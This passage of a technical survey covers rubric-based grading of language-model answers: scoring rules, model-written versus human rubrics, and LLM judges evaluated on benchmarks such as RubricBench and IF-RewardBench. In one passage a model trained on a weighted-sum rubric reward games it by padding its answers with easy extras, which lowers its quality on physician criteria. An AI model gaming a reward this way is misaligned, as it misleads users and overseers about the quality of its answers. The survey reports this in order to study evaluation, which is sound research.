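The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking even when the verdict on each criterion stays the same. B beats D on the plain average but loses when the criteria are weighted. Wen and colleagues require the better answer to meet every criterion the other meets and at least one more, which avoids this problem for some pairs. Under that requirement, A beats the other three answers and C beats D, but B can't be ranked against C or D.

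#### Plain averages and weights

The plain average is simple, but minor criteria can outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that names the wrong capital of France but scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem by counting the same strength several times.

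Weighting criteria helps if the weights are right. PRBench's experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things an answer should not do. But Aich and colleagues found that 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics they checked gave more weight to less essential criteria. Their "expert panel" was five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the finding shows a disagreement between a model and the experts who wrote the rubrics, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

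Yang and colleagues derive criterion weights from pairwise comparisons. They ask a model which of two criteria matters more, presenting them in both orders, and ignore the preference if it changes with the order. Each winner should get a fixed multiple of the loser's weight. If the multiple is 2, and c2 and c5 each beat c3 but tie with each other, the three weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When the comparisons aren't fully consistent, they compute the weights from the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix and can ask the model to reconsider.

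With the criteria and verdicts unchanged, these weights raised accuracy from 72.0% to 76.2% on RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following pairs, and from 77.1% to 79.5% on RubricBench. Asking the model directly for numerical weights gave only 72.3% and 77.8%. The team chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may inflate its results.

Qian and colleagues found that more elaborate ways of combining criteria changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.3 points. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings, because Qian's baseline already weighted criteria by importance. Together, the two studies suggest that sensible weights help but refining them further adds little.

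#### All-or-nothing and must-have scores

AdvancedIF (He et al.) uses all-or-nothing scoring, which is strict for long rubrics. If an answer has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it has only a 36% chance of passing. All-or-nothing scoring suits a leaderboard of policy models but ranks imperfect answers poorly, since B, C and D all score 0. Counting yes verdicts also produces many ties, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes. Five equally weighted criteria allow only six scores.

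Must-have criteria stop an answer from making up for a serious failure with points earned elsewhere. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) calls this pattern "gate-and-score". In one of its manufacturing tasks, a tool path that would cause a collision scores zero no matter how closely the finished part matches the design. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

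When a rubric's score is a weighted sum, a response can compensate for failing some criteria by meeting others, and training on that score can make a model's answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with such a sum as the reward, and the model learned to collect points for easy extras. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

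The team recovered a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria so that each group counted only if all its criteria were met. Their full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. In writing tasks, judges almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, so letting some criteria make up for others isn't harmful everywhere.

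Grouping is a compromise between weights and must-haves. With c2 and c5 in one group and the rest in another, answer B would score 0.3. But C and D would both score 0.7, because a group with one formatting failure scores the same as a group with three.

Before choosing a rule, an author can work out the highest score an answer could get after failing one essential criterion, which Aich and colleagues call failure score retention. For the shopping list, it is 0.8 with the plain average, 0.7 with the weights above, and 0 with must-haves. Must-haves are the best choice for dietary limits, safety rules and any other criterion whose failure would make the user discard the answer. An author should use them sparingly, because a single grading mistake on one can reduce the whole score to zero. Publishing the verdict on each criterion lets other researchers apply a different rule.

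### Tone, style and creative writing

Yes/no criteria work less well when a quality comes in degrees. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their format favours verifiability over nuance and may not capture quality in creative writing. Graders answering "Is the tone cheerful?" must decide how cheerful is enough, and two careful graders may decide differently.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that rubrics treat the parts of a creative work as independent, when in a story the characters' psychology shapes the plot. It also argues that rubrics fix their criteria in advance, while good writing can succeed in ways nobody anticipated. The team tried a detailed, tree-shaped annotation scheme of its own and reports that it failed for these reasons.

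There is evidence that experts can agree on creative quality without criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes research from 2004 that found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. It also describes an established technique that defines creativity by whether expert raters independently agree on it. By contrast, Qin and colleagues' experts agreed more on instruction following when they answered separate questions than when they gave an overall score.

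The two findings are compatible because following an instruction is narrower than writing well. If the user asks for a cheerful poem in four lines, the rubric only has to test whether the poem is cheerful and has four lines, not whether it is good. The objection is therefore most serious for requests such as "make it moving", where checking the constraint requires judging quality.

One option is to use a graded scale with a description for each level. EverydayBench leaves arithmetic and file structure to direct tests, and describes scores of 1, 3 and 5 for parts of the task that need qualitative judgement. For a cheerful shopping list, 1 might mean a flat or formal tone, 3 a friendly opening followed by neutral text, and 5 a cheerful tone throughout. Graders can still disagree about a 3, but they have the same descriptions to refer to.

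Another reply is to add a holistic score. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, grade each criterion yes, part or no, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. They combine the weighted average of these grades with the share of code checks passed and a judge's overall score out of ten, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α)

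With α set to 1, the method raised the accuracy of one open model on RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following pairs from 61.8% to 71.0%. That comparison tests all three parts together, so it doesn't show how much the holistic score contributed.

A holistic score can also let an answer's other strengths make up for a failed must-have. Suppose the judge gives the plain answer A 6 out of 10 and the friendlier answer B 8. With equal weights for the five criteria, and code checks for c1, c3 and c4, both answers score 0.87, because B's higher holistic score exactly offsets the penalty for including walnuts. It is safer to apply the must-haves first and use the holistic score only to compare answers that pass them.

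## Whether models can write the rubrics themselves

Human rubrics are expensive, and RubricBench needed nine expert annotators to produce them. A language model can draft a rubric in seconds, and many recent reward models write one for each new instruction before judging the answers. Zhang and colleagues designed RubricBench to test whether such rubrics are good enough, and their March 2026 results suggest that model-written rubrics often aren't. Later methods have narrowed the gap with human rubrics, mostly by learning from pairs of answers that already have preference labels.

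### The same judge with and without a human rubric

Each judge had to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the instruction and the two answers. In the second, it wrote a rubric from the instruction and then applied it. In the third, it applied the rubric the experts had written. The underlying model and its settings stayed the same throughout.

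| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) | Own-to-human gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

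For five of the seven judges, writing their own rubric added less than five points, while switching to the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. More capable judges were only slightly better at writing rubrics. Even with the human rubric, no judge scored above 86%, partly because judges sometimes misapply correct criteria.

Two people also judged 100 of the pairs, once with each kind of rubric. They were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. People following a poor rubric did worse than a model following a good one, which is strong evidence that the rubric was the main problem. The 61% doesn't measure people's unaided judgement, since they had to follow the rubric.

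Using more computation to write the rubrics didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed close to 57%. Two rounds of refinement moved Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.2%. Adding human criteria helped. With two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4%, higher than with a complete rubric of its own, and with eight it scored 85.3%.

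### Comparing two rubrics criterion by criterion

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the generated rubrics overlap with the human ones. Suppose a human rubric has M criteria, and a model's rubric matches H of them. The model's rubric has K criteria, and U of them match nothing in the human rubric.

rubric recall = H / M

hallucination rate = U / K

structural F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), where precision = 1 − hallucination rate

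Recall falls when the model misses human criteria, and the hallucination rate rises when it adds others. Structural F1 combines the two and is high only if recall and precision are both high. As an example, a model might write these six criteria for the shopping list:

| Model's criterion | Match in the human rubric |
|---|---|
| Is the list numbered? | c3 |
| Does the list have six items or fewer? | c4 |
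| Does the list leave out nuts? | c5 |
| Is the answer short? | None, because c1 sets a limit of 80 words |
| Does each item have a quantity? | None |
| Are the items grouped by section of the shop? | None |

The model found three of the five human criteria, so recall is 0.6. Three of the six criteria it wrote match no human criterion, so the hallucination rate is 0.5. Structural F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.55. The most serious omission is c2, the vegetarian diet, which the user mentioned a turn earlier.

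Any criterion without a match counts as a "hallucination" here, although the word normally refers to something a model has made up. This includes sensible criteria, such as asking for quantities on a shopping list, which many people would want. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so wording matters too. If the model had split c5 into "no walnuts" and "no cashews", both would count as hallucinated and c5 would count as missed.

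Zhang and colleagues applied these measures to five published methods for prompting a model to write criteria:

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Structural F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 |

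The low recall is more worrying than the hallucination rates. Even CheckEval, which starts from general criteria chosen by people, found only slightly more than half of what the experts considered essential. The hallucination rates look worse than they are, because most unmatched criteria were probably optional extras or differently worded. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the request. It gave the lowest rating, reserved for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones.

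The matching is also uncertain. A small Qwen model was used to match the criteria, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200. Since most generated criteria match nothing, a matcher that always answered "no match" might have scored nearly as high.

More overlap does not clearly lead to better verdicts either. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, RocketEval's rubrics had the higher F1 but gave 56.6% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for OpenRubric's. A more direct test is to grade the same answers with both rubrics and see whether the results agree. *Rubricon* (2026) does this with rubrics written by GPT-5.1. It grades eight answers per task, including some from newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a rubric should remain useful as the models it grades improve.

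### Requests that a rubric should not take literally

Some of the clearest failures in model-written rubrics involve requests that an assistant can't or shouldn't fulfil as written. One RubricBench user asks for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format and "to handle all the cases". The human rubric requires the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic, state which cases it supports, and provide code for those. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all cases and to include a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

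One answer gives a partial converter but claims it is complete. The other explains the difficulty and offers a converter with a limited scope. The human rubric favours the second answer, but the model's rubric favours the first because it treats the second as incomplete. The library criterion is plainly a mistake. The feasibility criterion is more debatable, since the user may only have meant "as many cases as possible", but a false claim of completeness would mislead even that user.

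Taking requests literally lowers accuracy most on safety pairs. If a user asks for harmful content, a rubric copied from the request favors the answer that provides it. Gemini-3-Flash was right on 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics, depending on the prompting method, and on about 90% with human rubrics, which specify when to refuse. Because safety pairs make up 7% of RubricBench, they account for only four or five points of the overall gap.

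### A smaller gap on instruction following

Only about 100 of RubricBench's pairs (8.8%) test instruction following, as the benchmark also covers chat, coding, science and safety. On those pairs, the human rubric raised Gemini-3-Flash from 74.2% to 85.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 62.9% to 71.0%. These gaps of 11 and 8 points are imprecise with so few pairs, but they are well below the 27 points that both judges show overall. A smaller gap makes sense because a model can copy the constraints into the rubric when the user states most of them.

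How the team chose the pairs also affects the scores. They kept a pair if the instruction was complex, if the worse answer looked better (at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted, or more confident in tone), or if model judges had made several reasoning errors on it. This selection lowers the no-rubric scores, and explains how DeepSeek-V3.2 could score 38.8% when guessing would give 50%. Much of its 19-point gain from writing a rubric may come from no longer favouring the more polished answer. Keeping pairs on which judges had reasoned badly probably also lowers the own-rubric scores, so the gap to human rubrics could be smaller on ordinary pairs.

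RewardBench 2 offers a broader comparison, though it has no human rubrics. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that self-written rubrics lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on this benchmark from 57.0% to 50.6% and hardly changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, which went from 68.3% to 68.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics had opposite effects in two categories, raising its accuracy on precise instruction following from 45.0% to 56.7% and lowering it on safety from 68.0% to 60.9%. When Qwen3-8B used DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics, its instruction-following score rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

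The instruction-following results come from only about 60 prompts, but they are consistent with the RubricBench breakdown, in which generated rubrics work best when the request contains the criteria. A tester who sees only an overall average could wrongly conclude that generated rubrics are useless for instruction following.

### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

If a model can't tell from the instruction which criteria matter, it might learn this from answers that people have already compared. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, turned existing preference data into rubrics in four steps:

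1. Show a language model an instruction and two or more answers, ranked from best to worst.
2. Ask it for criteria that explain the ranking. These include "hard rules" stated in the request and "principles" of general quality.
3. Have the same model judge the answers again using those criteria, and keep only the cases in which its verdict agrees with the label.
4. Fine-tune one model to write such rubrics from the instruction alone, and another to judge with them.

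The resulting system, Rubric-RM, consists of two 8-billion-parameter models. It averaged 70.1% across ten test scores, several of them for instruction following. The untrained base model averaged 57.7% when prompted to write and apply rubrics. Taking a majority vote over five judgements raised Rubric-RM's average to 73.0%. In one test case, the user asks for a vivid character description in "fewer than two paragraphs". Two other reward models chose a longer answer that broke the limit, but Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and chose correctly.

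Comparing answers helps the model find what is worth checking, but mistakes in the labels can carry over into the rubric. If a labeller had preferred the friendly shopping list with walnuts, the third step would keep any criterion that led to the same choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the data and the models that helped label it.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer and the judge to work together. Its system, Rubric-ARM, starts with fine-tuning on data like that of OpenRubrics and then alternates between two stages. The first trains the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, with one reward for choosing the labelled answer and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. The second trains the rubric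 writer while the judge stays fixed, rewarding each rubric that leads the judge to the labelled answer.

This raised the average on the same ten scores from 70.1% to 74.8%, or 76.2% with five votes. The order of the stages matters because an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer misleading feedback. Training the writer first lowered the average to 72.4% and cut the score on RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following items from 41.9% to 24.4%. Removing the format reward had a similar effect, which suggests that the judge has to be rewarded for checking every criterion. Rubric-ARM also writes shorter rubrics, and it judged 100 prompts in 34 seconds, while Rubric-RM took 105.

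The method rewards a rubric for producing the right verdict, whether or not its criteria are valid, so a misleading criterion could survive if it led the judge to the labelled answer. It is also unclear how much the rubrics contribute. When Yue and colleagues ran Rubric-ARM's judge without a rubric, its average rose from 60.8% to 62.0% on RewardBench 2 and from 79.4% to 85.5% on RewardBench. Much of the method's gain may therefore come from a better judge. Model size also still matters, since Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general model from 2025, averaged 78.5% in Xu and colleagues' own comparison.

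### Deciding whether to trust a rubric

A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2* on 300 pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. They sampled five rubrics per pair from the base model and had GPT-5 rate them. Without a rubric, a judge built on Qwen3-8B chose the better answer 61.0% of the time. A random rubric hardly changed that, but a highly rated one raised accuracy to 74.7% and a poorly rated one lowered it to 49.3%. Some of this difference follows from how the rubrics were rated, since GPT-5 partly considered how well they separated the better answer from the worse one.

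Their method, called C2, therefore teaches the judge to reject bad rubrics. To find examples, the team samples 16 rubrics for each labelled pair and measures how each one changes the judge's confidence:

margin = log(probability of the better answer) − log(probability of the worse answer)

A positive margin means the judge gives the right answer the higher probability. Suppose it gives the nut-free shopping list a probability of 0.6 without a rubric. The margin is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A rubric with a criterion about nuts might raise the probability to 0.9 and the margin to 2.20. It would count as helpful, because a helpful rubric must both produce the right verdict and increase the margin. A rubric with a criterion about charming descriptions might lower the probability to 0.2 and the margin to −1.39, and would count as misleading.

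The team keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. It trains the rubric writer to prefer the helpful one, and trains the judge both to tell the two kinds apart and to pick the better answer. In use, the judge first labels the new rubric, and if the label is "misleading", the system discards the rubric and judges again without one.

With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a reasoning judge trained on the same preference pairs. The ordinary judge reached about the same score as C2, 78.4%, when it used rubrics from a model four times as large. C2's ability to reject rubrics contributed more than its better rubric writer. When nine out of ten rubrics were poor, C2 scored 70% on the 300 pairs and the ordinary judge scored 52%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as a single judgement, but it was still about two points ahead when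 the ordinary judge used the same number of tokens to take a majority vote.

The benefit depends on the base model. With the weaker Tulu3-8B-SFT, C2 averaged 58.3%, while the ordinary judge reached 70.4% with rubrics from the larger model. Kawabata and Sugawara note that weaker models may throw out useful rubrics.

Another way to screen rubrics is to diagnose their faults. The nine faults in the previous section's checklist come from the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). Yue and colleagues used it to classify errors that Qwen3-8B made on RewardBench 2 with its own rubrics. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of the cases and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24.1%. These shares are approximate because DeepSeek-V4-Flash classified the errors. When Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a similar task, it labeled rubrics "misaligned" far too often, and the label was correct only a third of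 the time.

Statistical measures were better than a model at identifying faults in rubrics. Aich and colleagues computed 17 measures for each rubric, such as the number of criteria, how much they repeat one another, and how essential simulated experts rate them. A simple classifier using these measures identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude. However, the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, and a new rubric has no such original.

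Their tests also showed that merging several criteria into one raised the rubric's average relevance score, because the merged criterion touched on more of the task. A model trained to write rubrics and rewarded for relevance would therefore learn to write compound criteria, which are the hardest for graders to apply.

A rubric can also be sound but useless for choosing between two answers. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which studies medical benchmarks, calls this fault "low signal", meaning that the rubric gives nearly the same score to answers of clearly different quality. For preference pairs, this happens whenever both answers pass every criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that rubrics below a certain quality do harm, and the results from Kawabata and Sugawara support this. Testers should therefore always report a no-rubric score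 alongside the score with generated rubrics.

### Replacing the rubric with general guidance

Yue and colleagues argue that writing a rubric as a list of criteria is part of the problem. Every item on the list applies to every answer, and a model that writes the list from the instruction alone can't anticipate how the answers will differ. Their alternative, Eval-Skill, writes one set of guidance for a whole domain, such as factual questions or safety, and reuses it for every prompt in that domain. The guidance can include conditions, like "if the request is unsafe, check for a refusal first", and rules for breaking ties.

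The method needs 100 labelled cases from the domain:

1. A judge decides the cases without guidance, and a second model studies the verdicts alongside the correct answers.
2. The second model writes five different workflows for judging. The team tests each on all 100 cases, keeps the best two, and adds a merged version of them.
3. The judge decides the cases again with each workflow, and the second model adds principles based on the results.
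4. The team tests several combined versions and keeps whichever workflow or full set of guidance scores highest on the 100 cases.

After that, the guidance goes into the judge's prompt, so new instructions don't need their own rubrics. On RewardBench 2, the guidance raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.0% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%. On precise instruction following, Qwen3-8B rose from 30.0% to 42.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 45.0% to 76.1%.

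These gains are large, but the comparison is uneven because Eval-Skill learns from 100 labelled cases from the same part of the benchmark as the test items, while a self-written rubric uses none. The transfer results suggest that some of the improvement could come from learning how that benchmark is labelled. Guidance learned on RewardBench 2's "focus" items, which test whether an answer stays on topic, lowered accuracy on the benchmark's factuality items by 21 points. Guidance for mathematics and reasoning transferred much better.

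On medical answers from HealthBench, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved significantly. A single set of guidance for mixed domains didn't help the two smallest models, probably because they struggled to follow its branches. Someone using Eval-Skill to judge instruction following would need to check it on a second benchmark with different labelling rules.

### Newer results on RubricBench

Newer, stronger general models haven't closed the gap on their own. *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026) reports 60.3% accuracy on RubricBench with self-generated rubrics from GPT-5.4, almost the same as Gemini-3-Pro's result in March. The paper's own method scored about 24 points above self-generated rubrics with the same judge and came within 0.3 points of the human rubrics. It matched the human rubrics on instruction following but trailed them on safety, where human authors were better at setting the limits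 of a refusal.

Models can therefore be helped to write better rubrics, although one method's success on one benchmark doesn't show that it will work elsewhere. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, which may write better rubrics unaided.

For an instruction-following test, a model can reasonably draft criteria from the requirements the user stated. A person should then look for constraints from earlier turns, requests that can't be met as written, and cases that call for a refusal. Rubrics made by contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one are suitable for training a reward model, but they can't be used to check the preference labels independently, because they are derived from those labels.

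## Grading answers against the rubric

Once the rubrics are ready, each answer needs a yes or no on every criterion. People can give these verdicts, but testers with thousands of answers usually rely on code, a language model, or both. Any grader can make mistakes even when the rubric is sound, and how often it does depends partly on how the tester sets up the grader.

The setup also determines how many language model calls it takes to grade an answer. The table shows the number for a ten-criterion rubric.

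| Method | Calls per answer |
|---|---|
| One judge, whole rubric at once | 1 |
| One judge, one criterion per call | 10 |
| One judge, one criterion per call, with code checking three criteria | 7 |
| Five judges, whole rubric at once | 5 |
| Five judges, one criterion per call | 50 |

Grading 6,000 answers, about the number in IF-RewardBench, takes between 6,000 and 300,000 judge calls, depending on the method. Asking the judge for reasons makes each call longer but doesn't add calls.

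### Code or a judge

Code should check every criterion it can settle, because it takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. But many criteria that look mechanical require judgment. Wen and colleagues give the example of an instruction to bold all adjectives that express feelings. A program can find the bold words, but it can't identify which adjectives express feelings.

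Some criteria need both code and a model. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) combines them for length limits, because language models often miscount. A model picks out the relevant passages, a Python script measures them, and the judge revises its verdict using the measurements. If the user wants ten titles of at most eight words each, the model finds the titles and the script counts the words. This takes extra model calls, and the verdict can still be wrong if the model picks out the wrong passage.

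### How RubricEval tests a judge

Much of the evidence on how to set up a judge comes from RubricEval, which Pan and colleagues published in March 2026. Each of its 3,486 test items has an instruction, an answer and one criterion, and the judge must decide whether the answer meets the criterion. People wrote or checked all the criteria. Nine open models wrote the answers, so the failures are ones that models make.

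Models also produced the labels, in three stages:

1. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each graded the whole rubric in one call. The team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges graded each disputed criterion separately and gave reasons. The 2,034 criteria on which they now agreed became the Easy subset.
3. For the rest, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and each gave a verdict. The 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the Hard subset, and the team discarded the others.

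If the four judges disagree on four of a rubric's ten criteria in the first stage and on two in the second, the pipeline takes 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 calls. Having all four judges grade every criterion separately would take 40.

The team tested the pipeline on 506 cases with human labels. The four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. On disputed cases, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, o3 alone 79.9%, and the o3 and DeepSeek-R1 stage 85.4%. Two people then graded 160 items from the finished benchmark. Its labels matched theirs in 85% of cases, so about one label in seven may be wrong or debatable.

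The benchmark reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on violated ones, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7 |
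| GPT-4.1 | Not tested | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Not tested | 83.0 |
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8 |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the Hard subset, although many instruction-following benchmarks have used it as their grader.

o3's top score on the Hard subset is circular because o3 helped set the labels. A criterion entered the subset only if the four original judges disagreed, so at least one judge was wrong on each item. This selection works against GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low scores exaggerate how often they would fail on ordinary criteria. The scores of Gemini-3-Pro and gpt-oss-120b are more trustworthy because neither took part in the labelling.

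### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

Pan and colleagues also had two judges grade a sample of the items in four ways, varying whether the judge saw one criterion or the whole rubric and whether it gave reasons before its verdict.

| How the judge graded | GPT-4.1 (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, verdicts only | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| Whole rubric, reasons first | 70.4 | 69.9 |
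| One criterion per call, verdict only | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| One criterion per call, reasons first | 82.2 | 77.4 |

GPT-4.1 scored almost 19 points higher with the most thorough method than with the one that used the least compute. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to miss a criterion when it has to check many at once.

The way the team built the benchmark probably inflates the benefit of separate calls. It includes only items on which the four judges disagreed when they graded the whole rubric at once, so it leaves out the cases where that method gave consistent verdicts. The Easy labels are also verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other judges gave one criterion at a time, with reasons. When GPT-4.1 graded the Easy subset that way again, it scored 95.7%, which largely reflects agreement with its own earlier verdicts. On the Hard subset, separate calls raised its score by only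 4.2 points when it gave reasons under both methods. Qwen2.5-32B took no part in the labelling, so its overall gain of 7.5 points is a better estimate.

For IF-RewardBench, by contrast, Wen and colleagues had judges grade the whole rubric in one call, which they describe as cheaper and better suited to large reasoning models. Both findings may be right, because neither GPT-4.1 nor Qwen2.5-32B is a reasoning model. A reasoning model can go through the rubric one item at a time on its own before answering.

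In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026) ran three newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with a separate call for each criterion and with all criteria in one call. Their main comparison, between these judges and cheaper classifiers, had the same result with both methods. Separate calls cost more, but the cost rose much less than the number of calls did. One likely reason is that the judge writes about the same amount of explanation in total. They still treat separate calls as the standard method because a grader's impression of one quality can influence its verdict on another, which is known as the halo effect.

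Testers using a current reasoning model could grade a few hundred criteria both ways and compare the results with human verdicts. If both ways are equally accurate, the single call is the better choice.

The grading method also affects how much scores depend on the choice of judge. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same answers to CFBench, a Chinese instruction-following benchmark. When the judges saw the whole rubric and gave only verdicts, scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). When they graded one criterion per call and gave reasons before each verdict, scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A 12-point gap is still enough to change a policy model's place on a leaderboard, so scores from different judges are not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

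### Verdict alone or reasons first

In the four-way comparison, giving reasons first raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points, whether the judge saw one criterion or all of them. IF-RewardBench reports a similar effect. Wen and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of two models and measured how well their grades ranked the answers, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. GLM-4.6's tau fell from 0.422 to 0.284, while Qwen-3-32B's fell only from 0.285 to 0.253.

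These results seem to conflict with LLMBar, where reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial pairs. But GPT-4 was comparing whole answers there, and polished writing has less opportunity to sway a judge that only has to decide whether a list contains nuts.

Testers can also require the judge to cite evidence for every scoring decision so that a person can audit it, as in RULERS, a 2026 method described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. For c5, a judge that answers "no" would have to quote the item that contains nuts, while a judge that answers "yes" would have nothing to quote but could list every item it checked. The survey also cites research in which judges agreed more with human graders when given representative examples and less when the rubric was overly complex.

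### One judge or several

The easiest way to get several judgments is to run the same judge repeatedly and take a majority vote. On IF-RewardBench, five votes raised GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484, and more votes didn't raise it further. Qwen-3-32B gained almost nothing from voting. Voting corrects random errors but not errors the judge makes every time.

Using different models should help more if they make different mistakes. *GIM* has five judges grade every answer, three from Google and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. They compared LLM judges with "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When one of these models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure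 would be about 50%.

Most of their tests used graded scales for essays, dialogues and chat replies, on which human raters often disagree too. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect noisy labels or scoring conventions that nobody gave the judges. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy in Pan and colleagues' yes/no cases, where four unanimous judges were nearly always right. But when those judges disagreed, their majority vote was less accurate than o3 alone.

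Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for settling them. To build training data for IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues sampled several verdicts on each criterion and discarded the criterion if fewer than 75% of the verdicts agreed. A benchmark that discarded criteria this freely would lose its hardest cases, so people should judge those instead.

### Why missed violations matter most

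IF-RewardBench has reference verdicts on every criterion for 6,011 answers. Scripts produced some of the verdicts. For the rest, two people graded each answer independently and a third resolved their disagreements. The answers met 74.6% of the criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met, without checking, would be right about three-quarters of the time.

Wen and colleagues therefore report separate F1 scores for met and violated criteria. For violations, F1 combines recall, the share of real violations that the grader finds, with precision, the share of reported violations that are real. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.85 on met criteria and 0 on violated ones.

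| Grader | F1 on met criteria | F1 on violated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not set the labels | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 |

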